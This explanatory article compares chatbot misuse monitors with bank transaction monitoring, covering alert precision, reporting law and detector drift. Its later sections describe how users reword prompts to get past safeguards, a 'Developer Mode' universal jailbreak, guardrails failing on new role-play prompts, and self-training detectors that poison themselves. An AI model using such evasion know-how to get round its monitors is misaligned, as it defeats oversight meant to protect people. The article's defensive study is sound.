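# Keeping AI misuse monitors current: lessons from bank transaction monitoring

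## What do AI misuse monitors and bank transaction monitors do?

Companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use AI misuse monitors, made up of automated detectors and human reviewers, to find and stop people who use their services to cause harm. The harms include fraud, hacking, the sexual exploitation of children and the planning of violence. Banks have monitored their customers in a similar way for decades. Their transaction monitors automatically screen payments for signs of money laundering (passing off criminal proceeds as honest income) or other crime.

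Money launderers change their methods when banks learn to spot them. People who misuse AI also adapt, and AI systems gain new abilities, so a detector that worked last year may miss much of the misuse that matters now. Banks have had this problem for longer, and prosecutors and regulators have put many of the banks' failures on the public record. How much an AI company can learn from that record depends on how similar the two kinds of monitoring are.

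### One payment through a bank

Suppose a customer of a US bank deposits $9,000 in cash every day from Monday to Thursday. The bank's obligations come from the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. The *Statement Of Facts* in the Department of Justice's criminal case against TD Bank, which TD Bank accepted as part of its guilty plea, briefly describes how transaction monitoring should work.

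One of the bank's duties is to send the government a currency transaction report within 15 days of any cash transaction above $10,000, whether or not anything looks wrong. The report must identify both the account holder and the person who handed over the cash. Each of this customer's deposits is below that threshold, so the bank files no such report.

The other duty requires judgement. The bank's software checks the deposits against a series of detection rules, called scenarios, such as "cash deposits above a set sum within five days". The set sum is called the threshold. Thursday's deposit brings the total to $36,000. If the threshold is $30,000, the software raises an alert, which is a case for a person to review. With a threshold of $40,000, it raises no alert and nobody looks at the account.

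An analyst reviews the alert and decides whether the activity was suspicious. If there is an innocent explanation, such as the customer owning a restaurant with steady takings, the analyst closes the case. Otherwise, the case goes on to further investigation or to a suspicious activity report (SAR), which the bank must file with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. FinCEN is the US financial intelligence unit, a national office that receives these reports and makes them available to police. A case can also start without a software alert. At TD Bank, for example, employees could refer odd conduct through an internal reporting system. The bank's main part ends once it files the SAR. The report records a suspicion, and police and prosecutors are responsible for proving a crime.

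### One conversation through an AI service

Now suppose someone asks a chatbot for help with a program, and after a few messages the program begins to look like malware. The company's classifiers, which are models that score a text, conversation or account for how likely it is to be harmful, are already checking the conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several classifiers at once during a conversation, each a version of Claude that the company has instructed or trained to detect a particular kind of violation. Anthropic also compares hashes of uploaded images, a sort of digital fingerprint, with databases of known child sexual abuse material. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, also lists ordinary content filters and linear probes, which are small detectors that read a model's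 internal activity instead of its words.

A high score can change the reply before the user sees it. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to write malware, Anthropic can steer Claude's answer by adding instructions to its system prompt, the standing text that the model receives along with the user's message. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic stops the reply.

Blocking one reply leaves the person free to try again, so companies also act on accounts. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Trained reviewers read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because an automated flag may not capture intent. They can dismiss the case, send it up for closer review or find a violation. If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI closes the account, may ban the person's other accounts and tries to stop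 them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. If reviewers see signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates the case further using structured criteria. It notifies police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user has not spelled out a target, a means and a time.

A flag can lead to a ban or to a report to law enforcement, as two OpenAI cases show. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI's scans flagged an account in Canada in June 2025, and that the company banned it but did not tell the police. The following February, according to Canadian police, the 18-year-old account holder killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge and injured about 25. In the other case, a former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida typed plans to kill an ex-girlfriend into ChatGPT. An automatic flag sent the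 conversations to human reviewers, and OpenAI reported them to the FBI. According to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese account drawn from American press reports and the arrest warrant, the FBI passed the logs to the county sheriff about six days before the arrest. Detectives compared them with the man's text messages to the woman. He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation.

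Anthropic also has a slower process for misuse that shows only across many conversations. It summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for signs of trouble in the account as a whole. Its investigators also compare activity on the service with outside information, including talk on hacker forums, and publish their findings in threat reports. OpenAI's similar report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes, among other things, scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously the work of non-native speakers. A threat report is close to what banks call a typology, a written description of how a kind of crime works and what signs it leaves. It has little in common with a SAR, which concerns a particular customer and goes to an authority.

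Monitoring is one of several safeguards around a model. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, filter dangerous material out of the training data and restrict who may use certain abilities. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 survey from the research organisation GovAI, groups monitoring with access control as the two safeguards that apply once a model is in use. Both depend on the model running on somebody's service. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained parameters. A person who downloads one can run it on their own computer, where the developer can't monitor the conversations.

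### How often is an alert right?

Four quantities help describe how well such a detector works, in a bank or an AI company. The base rate is the share of all activity that is harmful. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, and the rest are misses, or false negatives. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to involve harmful activity, and it affects reviewers most directly.

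It is easy to confuse precision with the other measures, and the mistake is large when harm is rare. Take an invented service with 10 million conversations a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which sounds very good. On an average day it produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
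| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | about 10,090 | about 9,989,910 | 10,000,000 |

Only 90 of some 10,090 alerts are harmful, a precision of about 0.9%. The general formula is:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ [recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

With a base rate this low, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Perfect recall would raise precision only to about 1%, while cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise it to about 8%. For half the alerts to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one in 111,000 harmless conversations. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to performance here because a detector that never flagged anything would be right about 99.999% of conversations, compared with 99.9% for this classifier.

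A lower threshold catches more harm but also flags more innocent people. OpenAI attributed most of the gaps in ChatGPT's protections for people in distress to a classifier that underestimated how severe a conversation was, and it adjusted its thresholds in response. The right threshold depends on what happens after an alert. A precision of 0.9% may be tolerable if the only consequence is an extra instruction to the model to be careful, but it would be indefensible if every alert closed an account or sent police to someone's home. This is why people review alerts before the heavier penalties apply, as long as there are enough reviewers to read them.

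The figures for real services are mostly unknown. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no number of users or conversations to compare with that total, no figure for earlier quarters, and no number of referrals that led to arrests or charges. The total alone is not enough to calculate a base rate or precision.

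### Where banks and AI companies differ

The same arithmetic applies to both kinds of monitor, but they differ in what information they have and when they can act. A bank knows the amount, date and parties to a payment but has to infer its purpose. An AI company has the user's own words, which often include a statement of what the user wants to do. It can also withhold the answer, whereas transaction monitoring commonly raises an alert after the money has moved.

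Being able to read a user's words is less of an advantage than it seems, because an AI company may know very little about the user beyond the chat. Banks must carry out due diligence on their customers, so they usually know who somebody is and what that person does for a living. In the Tumbler Ridge case, police already knew of the shooter's mental-health crises and of guns in the home, while OpenAI had only the conversation, according to *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* from the Canadian think tank CIGI. Similarly, in the Florida case, detectives had the text messages that turned a chat log into evidence of threats against a real person.

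AI companies also write much of their own definition of harm, whereas legislatures define money laundering for banks. Anthropic's staff draft the Usage Policy that its classifiers enforce, with advice from outside specialists in fields such as terrorism and child safety. This lets the company add a new harm quickly. It also makes recall hard to interpret, because narrowing the policy reduces the number of misses even if the monitor catches no one new.

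Outsiders can test an AI service at almost no cost. Anyone with an account can send a request, see whether the model answers, then reword it and try again, hundreds of times if necessary. A launderer who wants to find a bank's thresholds has to open accounts and move real money through them, and the bank does not tell them when it raises an alert. Attackers can therefore search for a wording that gets through an AI service's safeguards, but companies can also pay outsiders to find it first, through red-teaming (authorised attempts to defeat a safeguard) and bug bounties. Testers can see a refusal but not a silent flag that sends the account to a reviewer, so this testing reveals far more about blocking than about the rest of the monitor.

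Neither banks nor AI companies usually learn the truth about the cases they did not flag. From March 2021, a laundering organisation that posed as a jewellery and precious-metals business held accounts at TD Bank for at least five shell companies. The bank knew that the companies shared signatories, yet it filed no SAR until police alerted it in April 2022, after nearly $120 million had passed through. After the Tumbler Ridge attack, OpenAI told Canada's AI minister in a letter that its system for catching returning users had failed to find the attacker's second ChatGPT account. The company discovered the account only after the attacker's name became public. Cases like these prove that monitors miss things, but they can't show how often, because they leave out the misses that nobody outside ever notices. Estimating those requires deliberately searching activity that the monitor did not flag.

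### What the law requires AI companies to report about their users

The largest difference is that US law requires banks to look for crime and report it, while AI companies have no such general duty. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, a bank must have internal controls, a responsible officer, staff training, independent audits and customer due diligence. The Department of Justice reads the law as also requiring controls that keep up with "new patterns of criminal activity". Some newer laws require large AI developers to report safety incidents, but these laws cover failures of the developer's own systems, not users who plan crimes.

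Child exploitation material is the one firm exception. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a law-journal article, explains that federal law requires online providers to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible after they gain actual knowledge of it. The report must include the complete communication. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026. That is far more than the 200-odd police referrals in the following quarter, but the difference is poor evidence of what a legal duty achieves, because known images are far easier to recognise than a sincere threat.

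US law allows, but does not require, a company to disclose user data in an emergency involving threats of violence. Anthropic makes such reports. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the case of a Florida woman who faces a felony charge over violent ideas she told Claude about. What a company hands over can also be disputed. In Brazil, police held a farmer for 54 days after OpenAI passed on conversations about killing his son. Rijo reports that the farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and complains that investigators received his side of the chat without ChatGPT's replies.

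Whether a company could be liable for staying silent is unsettled. The usual starting point is a Californian case that Fortune (2026) describes. In 1969 a patient told his therapist that he meant to kill a woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist alerted campus police, who briefly detained the man and then released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the patient killed her. The California Supreme Court held in 1976 that a therapist with good reason to believe that a patient seriously endangers an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Lior (2026) argues in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* that AI firms should have a similar duty, partly because it would clear up the present uncertainty. The analogy is strained in at least one respect, because a therapist has met the patient, while an AI firm has not met its user.

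In The New York Times' *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), Marple, who runs the AI-risk nonprofit Maiden Labs, proposed that chatbot companies file suspicious activity reports (SARs), as banks do. Zadig, Yahoo's security chief, replied that requiring reports might make companies agents of the government and their investigations unconstitutional searches. Mike German, a former FBI agent, feared that police would be overwhelmed by reports they could not act on, and CIGI expects that a legal duty would push companies to report anything ambiguous. The worked example gives some support to the worry about too many reports, at least if companies reported raw alerts. Banks file a SAR only after an analyst's review, and AI companies could do the same, but fear of a penalty would still push reviewers to report when in doubt. The child-exploitation law suggests a possible way around Zadig's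 objection, because it requires providers to report material only once they know of it, though under a similar rule a company that did not look for misuse would have nothing to report.

Legislators have so far concentrated on how chatbots treat their users. Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, and *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares them. Common themes include disclosure that the user is talking to an AI, safeguards for minors and protocols for intervening in a crisis. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. A chatbot must detect a crisis before it can follow a crisis protocol, so these laws contain a narrow duty to monitor, though the purpose is to help the user.

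Canada may go further with *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, introduced in June 2026, which would require chatbot services to have emergency measures for crises and to publish digital safety plans. If a user expressed an intention to commit suicide or seriously injure someone else, the service would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service with a human available, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). The law firm notes that the bill relies on publication instead of a duty to report incidents. According to another firm, McCarthy Tétrault, operators would have to describe any protocols for alerting police and disclose how often they use them. The bill had not become law by October 2026, when the justice minister tabled a statement on its compatibility with the Canadian Charter of Rights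 and Freedoms, reproduced in Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026).

Until a law of that kind passes, the public depends largely on what companies choose to publish about how they handle dangerous users. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo found no commitment in the announcement to publish account bans or referrals by country.

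## Has transaction monitoring reduced crime?

Proposals to make AI companies report dangerous users, as banks report suspicious customers, assume that the banks' reports do some good. There is fair evidence that the reports help investigators build cases, mostly against people they already knew about. There is no good evidence that the reports have reduced money laundering, but the figures are too weak to rule this out.

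### Reports filed, money spent and money seized

US banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million SARs in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports. The UK total for the year to March 2025 was 866,616 SARs, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*. These are the most reliable figures on the subject, because the authorities only have to count the reports they receive.

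The costs are much less certain. A common figure for the US and Canada is $61 billion a year, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) takes from a study by LexisNexis, which sells compliance products. This figure covers all work against financial crime, not just reporting. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied 11 institutions and found that reporting made up 28% of their compliance costs on average and identity checks 29%, according to Reg Report's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020).

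Even the time needed to file one SAR is in dispute. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* compares FinCEN's estimate of 1.98 hours with an average of 21.41 hours in a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks. At 4.8 million SARs a year, the totals are about 9.5 million and 103 million hours. The government has only recently begun to collect its own cost data from businesses other than banks. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that FinCEN will first test its survey on money services businesses.

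Few SARs lead to follow-up that the bank can see. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* reports figures from 19 large banks, which reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 SARs in 2017. Among the banks that kept track, police or other agencies followed up on a median of 4% of SARs. If that rate held for all 19, about one alert in 625 led to an inquiry. The follow-up rate understates how much investigators use SARs, since they can read one without contacting the bank. In *The Future of Transaction Monitoring*, Redhead (2021) drew on 63 interviews and published material to estimate that under 10% of reports were of immediate use to police, but warned that such data are hard to collect.

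The best direct measurement comes from computer logs, but it covers cash reports, not SARs. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. For SARs, ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) describes an earlier GAO review, which found that agencies mostly don't record how they use bank reports or whether the reports affect a case. FinCEN therefore can't tell banks in any detail which reports were useful.

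The share of criminal money that authorities recover is the weakest figure. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) estimates that anti-money laundering policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the underlying figures: authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion a year, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. Pol's abstract, reproduced in Climateer Investing's *Anti-money laundering* (2021), warns that the data are poorly validated.

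Nobody knows the size of the criminal economy, so the result depends heavily on which estimate is used. The most popular estimate, that criminals launder 2% to 5% of world GDP, dates from 1998. Public Accountant's *How effective is AML regulation at reducing money laundering?* converts it to between $800 billion and $2 trillion for 2025. Dividing Pol's $3 billion by that range gives roughly 0.15% to 0.4%. A 2011 UN report cited by Redhead put the share at under 1%. The UK denied suspects a record £382.6 million in 2024–25, according to the Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026), but that is small next to these totals.

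### Has laundering declined?

Pol's comparison of costs with seizures treats recovered money as the only benefit, which most defenders of the system would reject. A broader review, Nazzari and Reuter's *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (2025), reached a similar verdict, finding no evidence that money laundering is declining or becoming more difficult or expensive. Nazzari and Reuter blame governments as well as banks. The US, for example, pressed other countries to adopt the system but left its own lawyers and estate agents out of important parts of it, as the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) explains. The poor results may therefore be due more to gaps in the system than to a flaw in the idea of monitoring. Nazzari and Reuter also caution that the evidence supports only tentative conclusions either way, according to the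 Central Bank of The Bahamas' *Research Proceedings on the 6th Bahamas Conference on Financial Crime* (2025).

More reports do not reliably bring more convictions. Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025), in *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?*, compared reports filed in 28 EU countries between 2006 and 2014 with laundering convictions up to 2016. In their initial analysis, convictions seemed to rise with reports, though each extra report added less than the one before. But both were rising over time across the EU, and once the researchers allowed for that trend, they found no statistically reliable link within countries. They counted only laundering convictions, so their measure misses some of what the reports achieve, such as when bank records help convict a drug dealer of drug offences.

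The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets international anti-money-laundering standards, found that countries that complied well with them did not necessarily have less illegal activity, according to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026). The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes research, co-authored by its economist Alessandro Peri, on how anti-laundering rules in one part of the world can cause laundering to take hold elsewhere. Similarly, a user banned for AI misuse can switch to another service or to an open-weight model.

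### The case for the reports

The main defence of transaction monitoring is that the reports are very useful once an investigation is under way. The IRS (2026) states that its criminal investigators searched bank filings in 94% of their cases in fiscal 2025. In 88.6% of the cases they opened, the main subject already appeared in at least one filing. Yet only 11.7% of their investigations began with a filing. FinCEN states that 38.8% of the FBI's active investigations into complex financial crime had links to the reports.

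In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Anthony (2026) draws on that 11.7% to estimate that a year's 28.7 million reports started only about 275 tax-agency investigations. The estimate rests on average caseloads from earlier years and appears to count only cases that began with a SAR. Including cases that began with other filings raises it to about 308. The comparison between reports and investigations is also lopsided, because three-quarters of the reports are routine cash reports and the tax agency is only one of 464 agencies that can search the database.

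Anthony's stronger argument is that if reports help only after police suspect someone, that is a poor reason to collect millions of them in advance, since police could get a warrant for the records instead. But police with a warrant need to know which bank to ask, while a central database covers them all. The value of that convenience depends partly on how much weight one gives to the privacy of everyone else in the database.

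FinCEN also cites a survey in which 86% of some 1,400 users said the data had helped them open a new investigation or examination. That figure is a share of users and the 11.7% is a share of cases, so both can be right, though Anthony sees a conflict between them. The survey is still weak evidence, because respondents were judging whether a free source of information was useful, and FinCEN itself warns about the low response rate.

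Deterrence is harder to assess. Almost every country requires banks to report suspicious transactions, so there is no comparable country without monitoring to measure against. If banks had become harder to use, launderers should be charging more. There is no sign of this in Nazzari and Reuter's review, which counts against a large and growing deterrent effect. But it doesn't show how much more laundering there would be if banks stopped monitoring.

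Part of the difficulty is that officials disagree about what the policy is for. Policymakers and prosecutors across the EU gave Ferwerda a range of answers (*The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, 2018). An AI company also has to decide what its monitor is for. A monitor meant to stop an attack today needs fast, accurate alerts, while one meant to supply evidence later mainly needs good records.

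### How fines can produce too many reports

In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), the economist Előd Takáts showed how pressure to report can make reports less useful. The title refers to the fable of the boy who raised so many false alarms that nobody came when a real wolf appeared.

In the model, a bank watches money transfers and the government decides which to investigate. The numbers below are invented to fit the model, with far more crime than in real life to keep the arithmetic simple. Of every 1,000 transfers, 100 are laundering. If the bank pays to monitor them, it sees a warning sign in 90% of the laundering transfers and 10% of the honest ones. So 180 transfers show a warning sign, and half of those are laundering. Of the 820 that show no sign, 10, or about 1.2%, are laundering.

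The government can't see the warning signs, only whether the bank filed a report. It investigates harder when laundering is more likely, but investigation is expensive. With the same costs in each case, its best response gives these results:

| What the bank does | Reports | Share of reports that are laundering | Laundering cases prosecuted, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only transfers with a warning sign | 180 | 50% | 74 |
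| Reports everything | 1,000 | 10% | 16 |
| Does not monitor or report | 0 | – | 16 |

Reporting everything is as uninformative as reporting nothing, and it costs more.

A bank may do it anyway because of how the fines work. It pays a fine if the government uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, but pays nothing for reporting an honest customer. For a transfer with no warning sign, it therefore files a report if:

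chance of laundering × chance that the government uncovers it × fine > cost of filing

Suppose that filing costs $50 and the government uncovers 2% of unreported laundering. The left-hand side is then about 0.012 × 0.02 × the fine, which exceeds $50 once the fine passes about $205,000. Above that level, the bank reports everything. If monitoring costs $10 per transfer, a fine below about $10,600 is too low to make monitoring worthwhile. As fines rise from zero, prosecutions first increase and then fall back to their starting level.

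Surprisingly, the model implies that the fine for each missed case should be lower for more serious crimes, because the government investigates these harder and so is already more likely to catch the bank. Takáts suggests that the tougher penalties of the Patriot Act, passed after the September 11 attacks, may have been an understandable mistake. Besides lower fines, the paper proposes a fee for each report, which the government could pay back to the industry as a whole, and a "safe harbour" that temporarily protects banks with good reporting records from fines.

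### Do banks really cry wolf?

Takáts's result assumes that a bank can report a transfer as suspicious but can't indicate how suspicious it is. The bank is never certain that a transfer is criminal, has to pay to monitor, and can't later prove what it knew at the time. Takáts also treats banks as honest informants. That is doubtful, because launderers can be profitable customers and, according to the Global Anticorruption Blog, many violations have involved a bank's board. Lower fines could encourage such a bank to ignore laundering.

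Takáts tested the model against US trends. Fines rose steeply from the mid-1990s. Annual filings by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, but federal laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. These trends fit the model, but opposite trends over a few years can have many causes, including a change in prosecutors' priorities after 2001.

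Evidence from later studies is mixed. Jensen and colleagues report that dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues used data on Italian banks and concluded that bankers there probably do cry wolf. But Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks before and after inspections and found that inspections increased reporting, and not only of low-quality cases. Moderate pressure may therefore improve reporting, as the model predicts for mid-range fines.

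There is plenty of testimony that banks file defensively. Bank compliance officers told Jensen and colleagues that they call such filings "cover-my-ass reports". In Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, an investigator named Horton complains that "if everything is important, then nothing is important". How much damage these reports do is less clear. Unnecessary reports make it harder to pick out a new suspect, but they barely hinder a detective searching for a name. This may be why bank filings turn up in most tax-agency investigations but start few of them.

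### How an AI company could end up crying wolf

A law that punished AI companies only for threats they failed to report would create the incentive that Takáts describes. Lawsuits from victims' families would do the same if courts allowed them but didn't let wrongly reported users sue. Bad publicity can have the same effect without any law, because an attacker the company failed to report makes headlines, while an unnecessary police visit may never become public. Managers could also create this incentive by disciplining reviewers for missed cases but never for needless referrals, or by treating a rising number of referrals as success.

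AI companies have two advantages over the bank in the model. They can send police the user's actual words and explain how confident they are, so a report need not be a yes or no. They can also record what a reviewer saw, so a regulator could judge the decision on the evidence available at the time instead of on what the user later did. A safe harbour for following a sound procedure would therefore be easier to run for AI companies than for banks. A fee for each report seems riskier, because it would discourage reviewers from reporting uncertain cases in which someone's life may be in danger.

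### Innocent customers

Over-reporting also harms people whom banks wrongly suspect. Maryland Today's *Banks’ Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist* describes Alida, a retired woman whose card was declined at a grocery till. Someone had deposited a $10,000 cheque in her account, probably after stealing her identity. The bank called her a criminal and closed the account. She could not access her social security payments, no other bank in Maryland would accept her as a customer, and she borrowed money from her daughters for a month. It took 16 months and a volunteer lawyer to get the bank to withdraw its red flag and to get her name removed from two databases of suspected fraudsters, and the bank never explained its actions.

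Appeals are difficult partly because US law forbids a bank to tell customers that it has filed a SAR about them, so a customer may have to contest an accusation without knowing what it is. Banks also have little reason to investigate carefully when closing an account is cheaper. Anthony notes that FinCEN's annual review leaves out the costs to people who lose their accounts, and stories like Alida's can't show how common such mistakes are.

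Some banks avoid whole groups of customers, a practice known as de-risking. Reuter gives the examples of a Russian student whose bank finds it easier to close the account than to check transfers from home, and a Somali refugee whose bank won't send money to relatives in case it reaches terrorists. The Global Anticorruption Blog reports that banks also commonly cut ties with low-income countries, and that South Sudan has had trouble getting international finance because it cannot meet the Financial Action Task Force's standards.

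An AI company could make the same mistakes. Because harmful use is so rare, automatically banning every flagged user would mostly shut out innocent people. A company might also find it cheaper to refuse all questions about computer security than to tell defenders from attackers. OpenAI's human review and appeals should reduce wrongful bans, but outsiders can't calculate how often wrongful bans still happen without knowing the number of bans, appeals and successful appeals. A successful appeal also doesn't undo a report to the police or an arrest that follows from it.

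Losing access to a chatbot is usually less serious than losing a bank account, though it could be costly for someone whose business depends on it. The user can normally sign up with a competitor. That would be harder if AI companies shared lists of banned users, and someone wrongly banned by one company could then be in much the same position as Alida.

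## How does a detector go out of date, and does retraining fix it?

A detector learns from past examples, so it works well only while new cases resemble them. Concept drift is a change over time in the data, or in what counts as harmful, that makes a fixed detector less accurate. Retraining on recent cases can correct gradual changes with little effort, sometimes without new human labels. It works much less well when attackers switch to unfamiliar methods, and it cannot teach a detector a new definition of harm unless people supply new examples.

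### What can change

Let x stand for what the detector receives, such as a payment record or a user's message, and let y be the correct label, harmful or harmless. P(x) is the mix of inputs, meaning how common each kind of payment or message is. P(y) is the base rate of harm. P(y|x), read as "the probability of y given x", is the chance that a particular input counts as harmful. Any of these can change:

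| What changes | Bank example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| P(x), the mix of inputs | Customers switch from cash to instant transfers | Users start pasting in whole programs instead of asking short questions |
| P(y), the base rate | A gang recruits hundreds of students to pass stolen money through their accounts | A popular video teaches people to write scam messages with a chatbot |
| P(y\|x), which inputs count as harmful | A government imposes sanctions on a company, so a routine payment to it becomes illegal | The AI company bans a kind of request that it used to allow |

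The base rate cannot change on its own, because it follows from the other two:

P(y) = sum over all inputs x of P(y|x) × P(x)

Either harmful kinds of input have become more common, or the same inputs have become more likely to be harmful. Researchers therefore mostly sort drift by the other two quantities, the distribution of inputs, P(x), and the probability that a given input is harmful, P(y|x). *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) calls a change in P(x) virtual drift and a change in P(y|x) real drift.

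A change in the base rate affects precision even if the detector's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. In the invented AI service described earlier, precision would rise from about 0.9% to about 8% if harm became ten times as common. A change in P(x) hurts performance when the detector handles the newly common inputs badly. A change in P(y|x) makes some of the old training labels wrong, so adding more old data makes the detector worse.

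P(y|x) can change even when users behave as before, most simply because the policy has been rewritten. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) added a clause to a safety policy that made it a violation for an assistant to agree to help with a harmful request, even if the reply contained nothing harmful. On one of its two datasets, two classifiers that had never learned this rule had about 12 percentage points lower recall on violations of it than on violations of the rules they had learned. A third classifier, whose training had covered the rule, caught 91% of the violations.

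A more capable model can have the same effect. Suppose a user asks for a program that breaks into a certain type of server. One year's model writes code that doesn't run, but the next year's writes code that works. The message is identical, but answering it has become much more dangerous. A detector that reads only the user's message can't detect the difference. If it also reads the reply, the upgrade changes x too, so the detector at least has something new to react to.

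### Attackers who respond to the detector

Much drift comes from changes in behavior that the detector didn't cause, such as people adopting a new payment app or students returning in September and asking an AI for help with essays. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) separates this natural drift from adversarial drift, in which the system's own decisions affect what fraudsters do next.

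Natural drift may miss a detector's weak points, but attackers reuse and share whatever gets through, so attacks collect where the detector is weakest. Retraining closes that gap, and attackers then look for another. An AI company therefore can't expect adversarial drift to settle down once its detector has been trained on enough data.

Harmful inputs tend to change more than harmless ones. *ADAPT* (2025), a paper on malware detection, describes drift as affecting malicious programs more often than ordinary software. A detector's recall can therefore fall while its false-positive rate stays steady and few users complain.

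Drift can also cause false alarms. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a guardrail that the Chinese company Sangfor runs for its customers. A guardrail is a small model that screens the messages going into and out of a larger one. The version Sangfor deployed in March 2026 caught only 43% of harmful requests for help with gambling. On a new style of role-play prompt, it caught 97% of the harmful cases but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones. Ming and colleagues chose threats that had got past the guardrail, so these figures show how badly a detector can do on new material but are a poor measure of its overall performance.

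### Retraining a detector on its own labels

One remedy is to retrain the detector every week on recent cases that people have labeled, but this is expensive. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a detector could keep up without new human labels.

They studied jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. They focused on universal jailbreaks, reusable texts to which a user can attach any harmful question. A popular one told ChatGPT to act as if it were in a "Developer Mode" and ended with a space for the question.

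The dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries from February to December 2023. The benign queries come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from online forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers checked and relabelled them by hand. The other 3,000 are partly simulated. The researchers used archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people voted for the jailbreaks that worked, to estimate which ones people would have used each day. They drew ten a day, some by total votes and others by how quickly they were gaining votes, and attached a different harmful question to each.

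Piet and colleagues then trained a small language model as a classifier, using human labels for the first month only. When they left it alone, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They compared it with two versions that they retrained every week, setting each to a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

| Retraining | Share of jailbreaks missed over the whole period |
|---|---|
| None | about 4% |
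| Weekly, with human labels for every prompt | 0.3% |
| Weekly, with the classifier's own labels | 0.3% |

The technique in the last row is called self-training. Each week, the current classifier labels all the new prompts. The researchers add these prompts to the training set, treating the labels as correct, then train a new classifier on everything collected so far.

A classifier can improve by learning from its own answers. Suppose, as an invented example, that a type of jailbreak contains ten telltale phrases, that the classifier flags any prompt with at least six phrases it has been trained on, and that attackers replace one phrase a month. A fixed classifier fails after five months, when only five of the original phrases remain. A classifier that is retrained monthly still recognises nine of the ten phrases after the first change, so it flags the prompts correctly. The new phrase then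 enters the training set with the label "harmful", and after retraining the classifier recognises all ten phrases again.

Now suppose the attackers replace all ten phrases at once. The classifier recognises none of the new phrases and labels the prompts harmless. Retraining on those labels then teaches it that the new jailbreak is safe, which makes the jailbreak harder to catch later. *ADAPT* calls this self-poisoning. *MORPH* (2024), another malware paper, likewise presents self-training as suited to gradual change, and combines it with human labels for selected cases.

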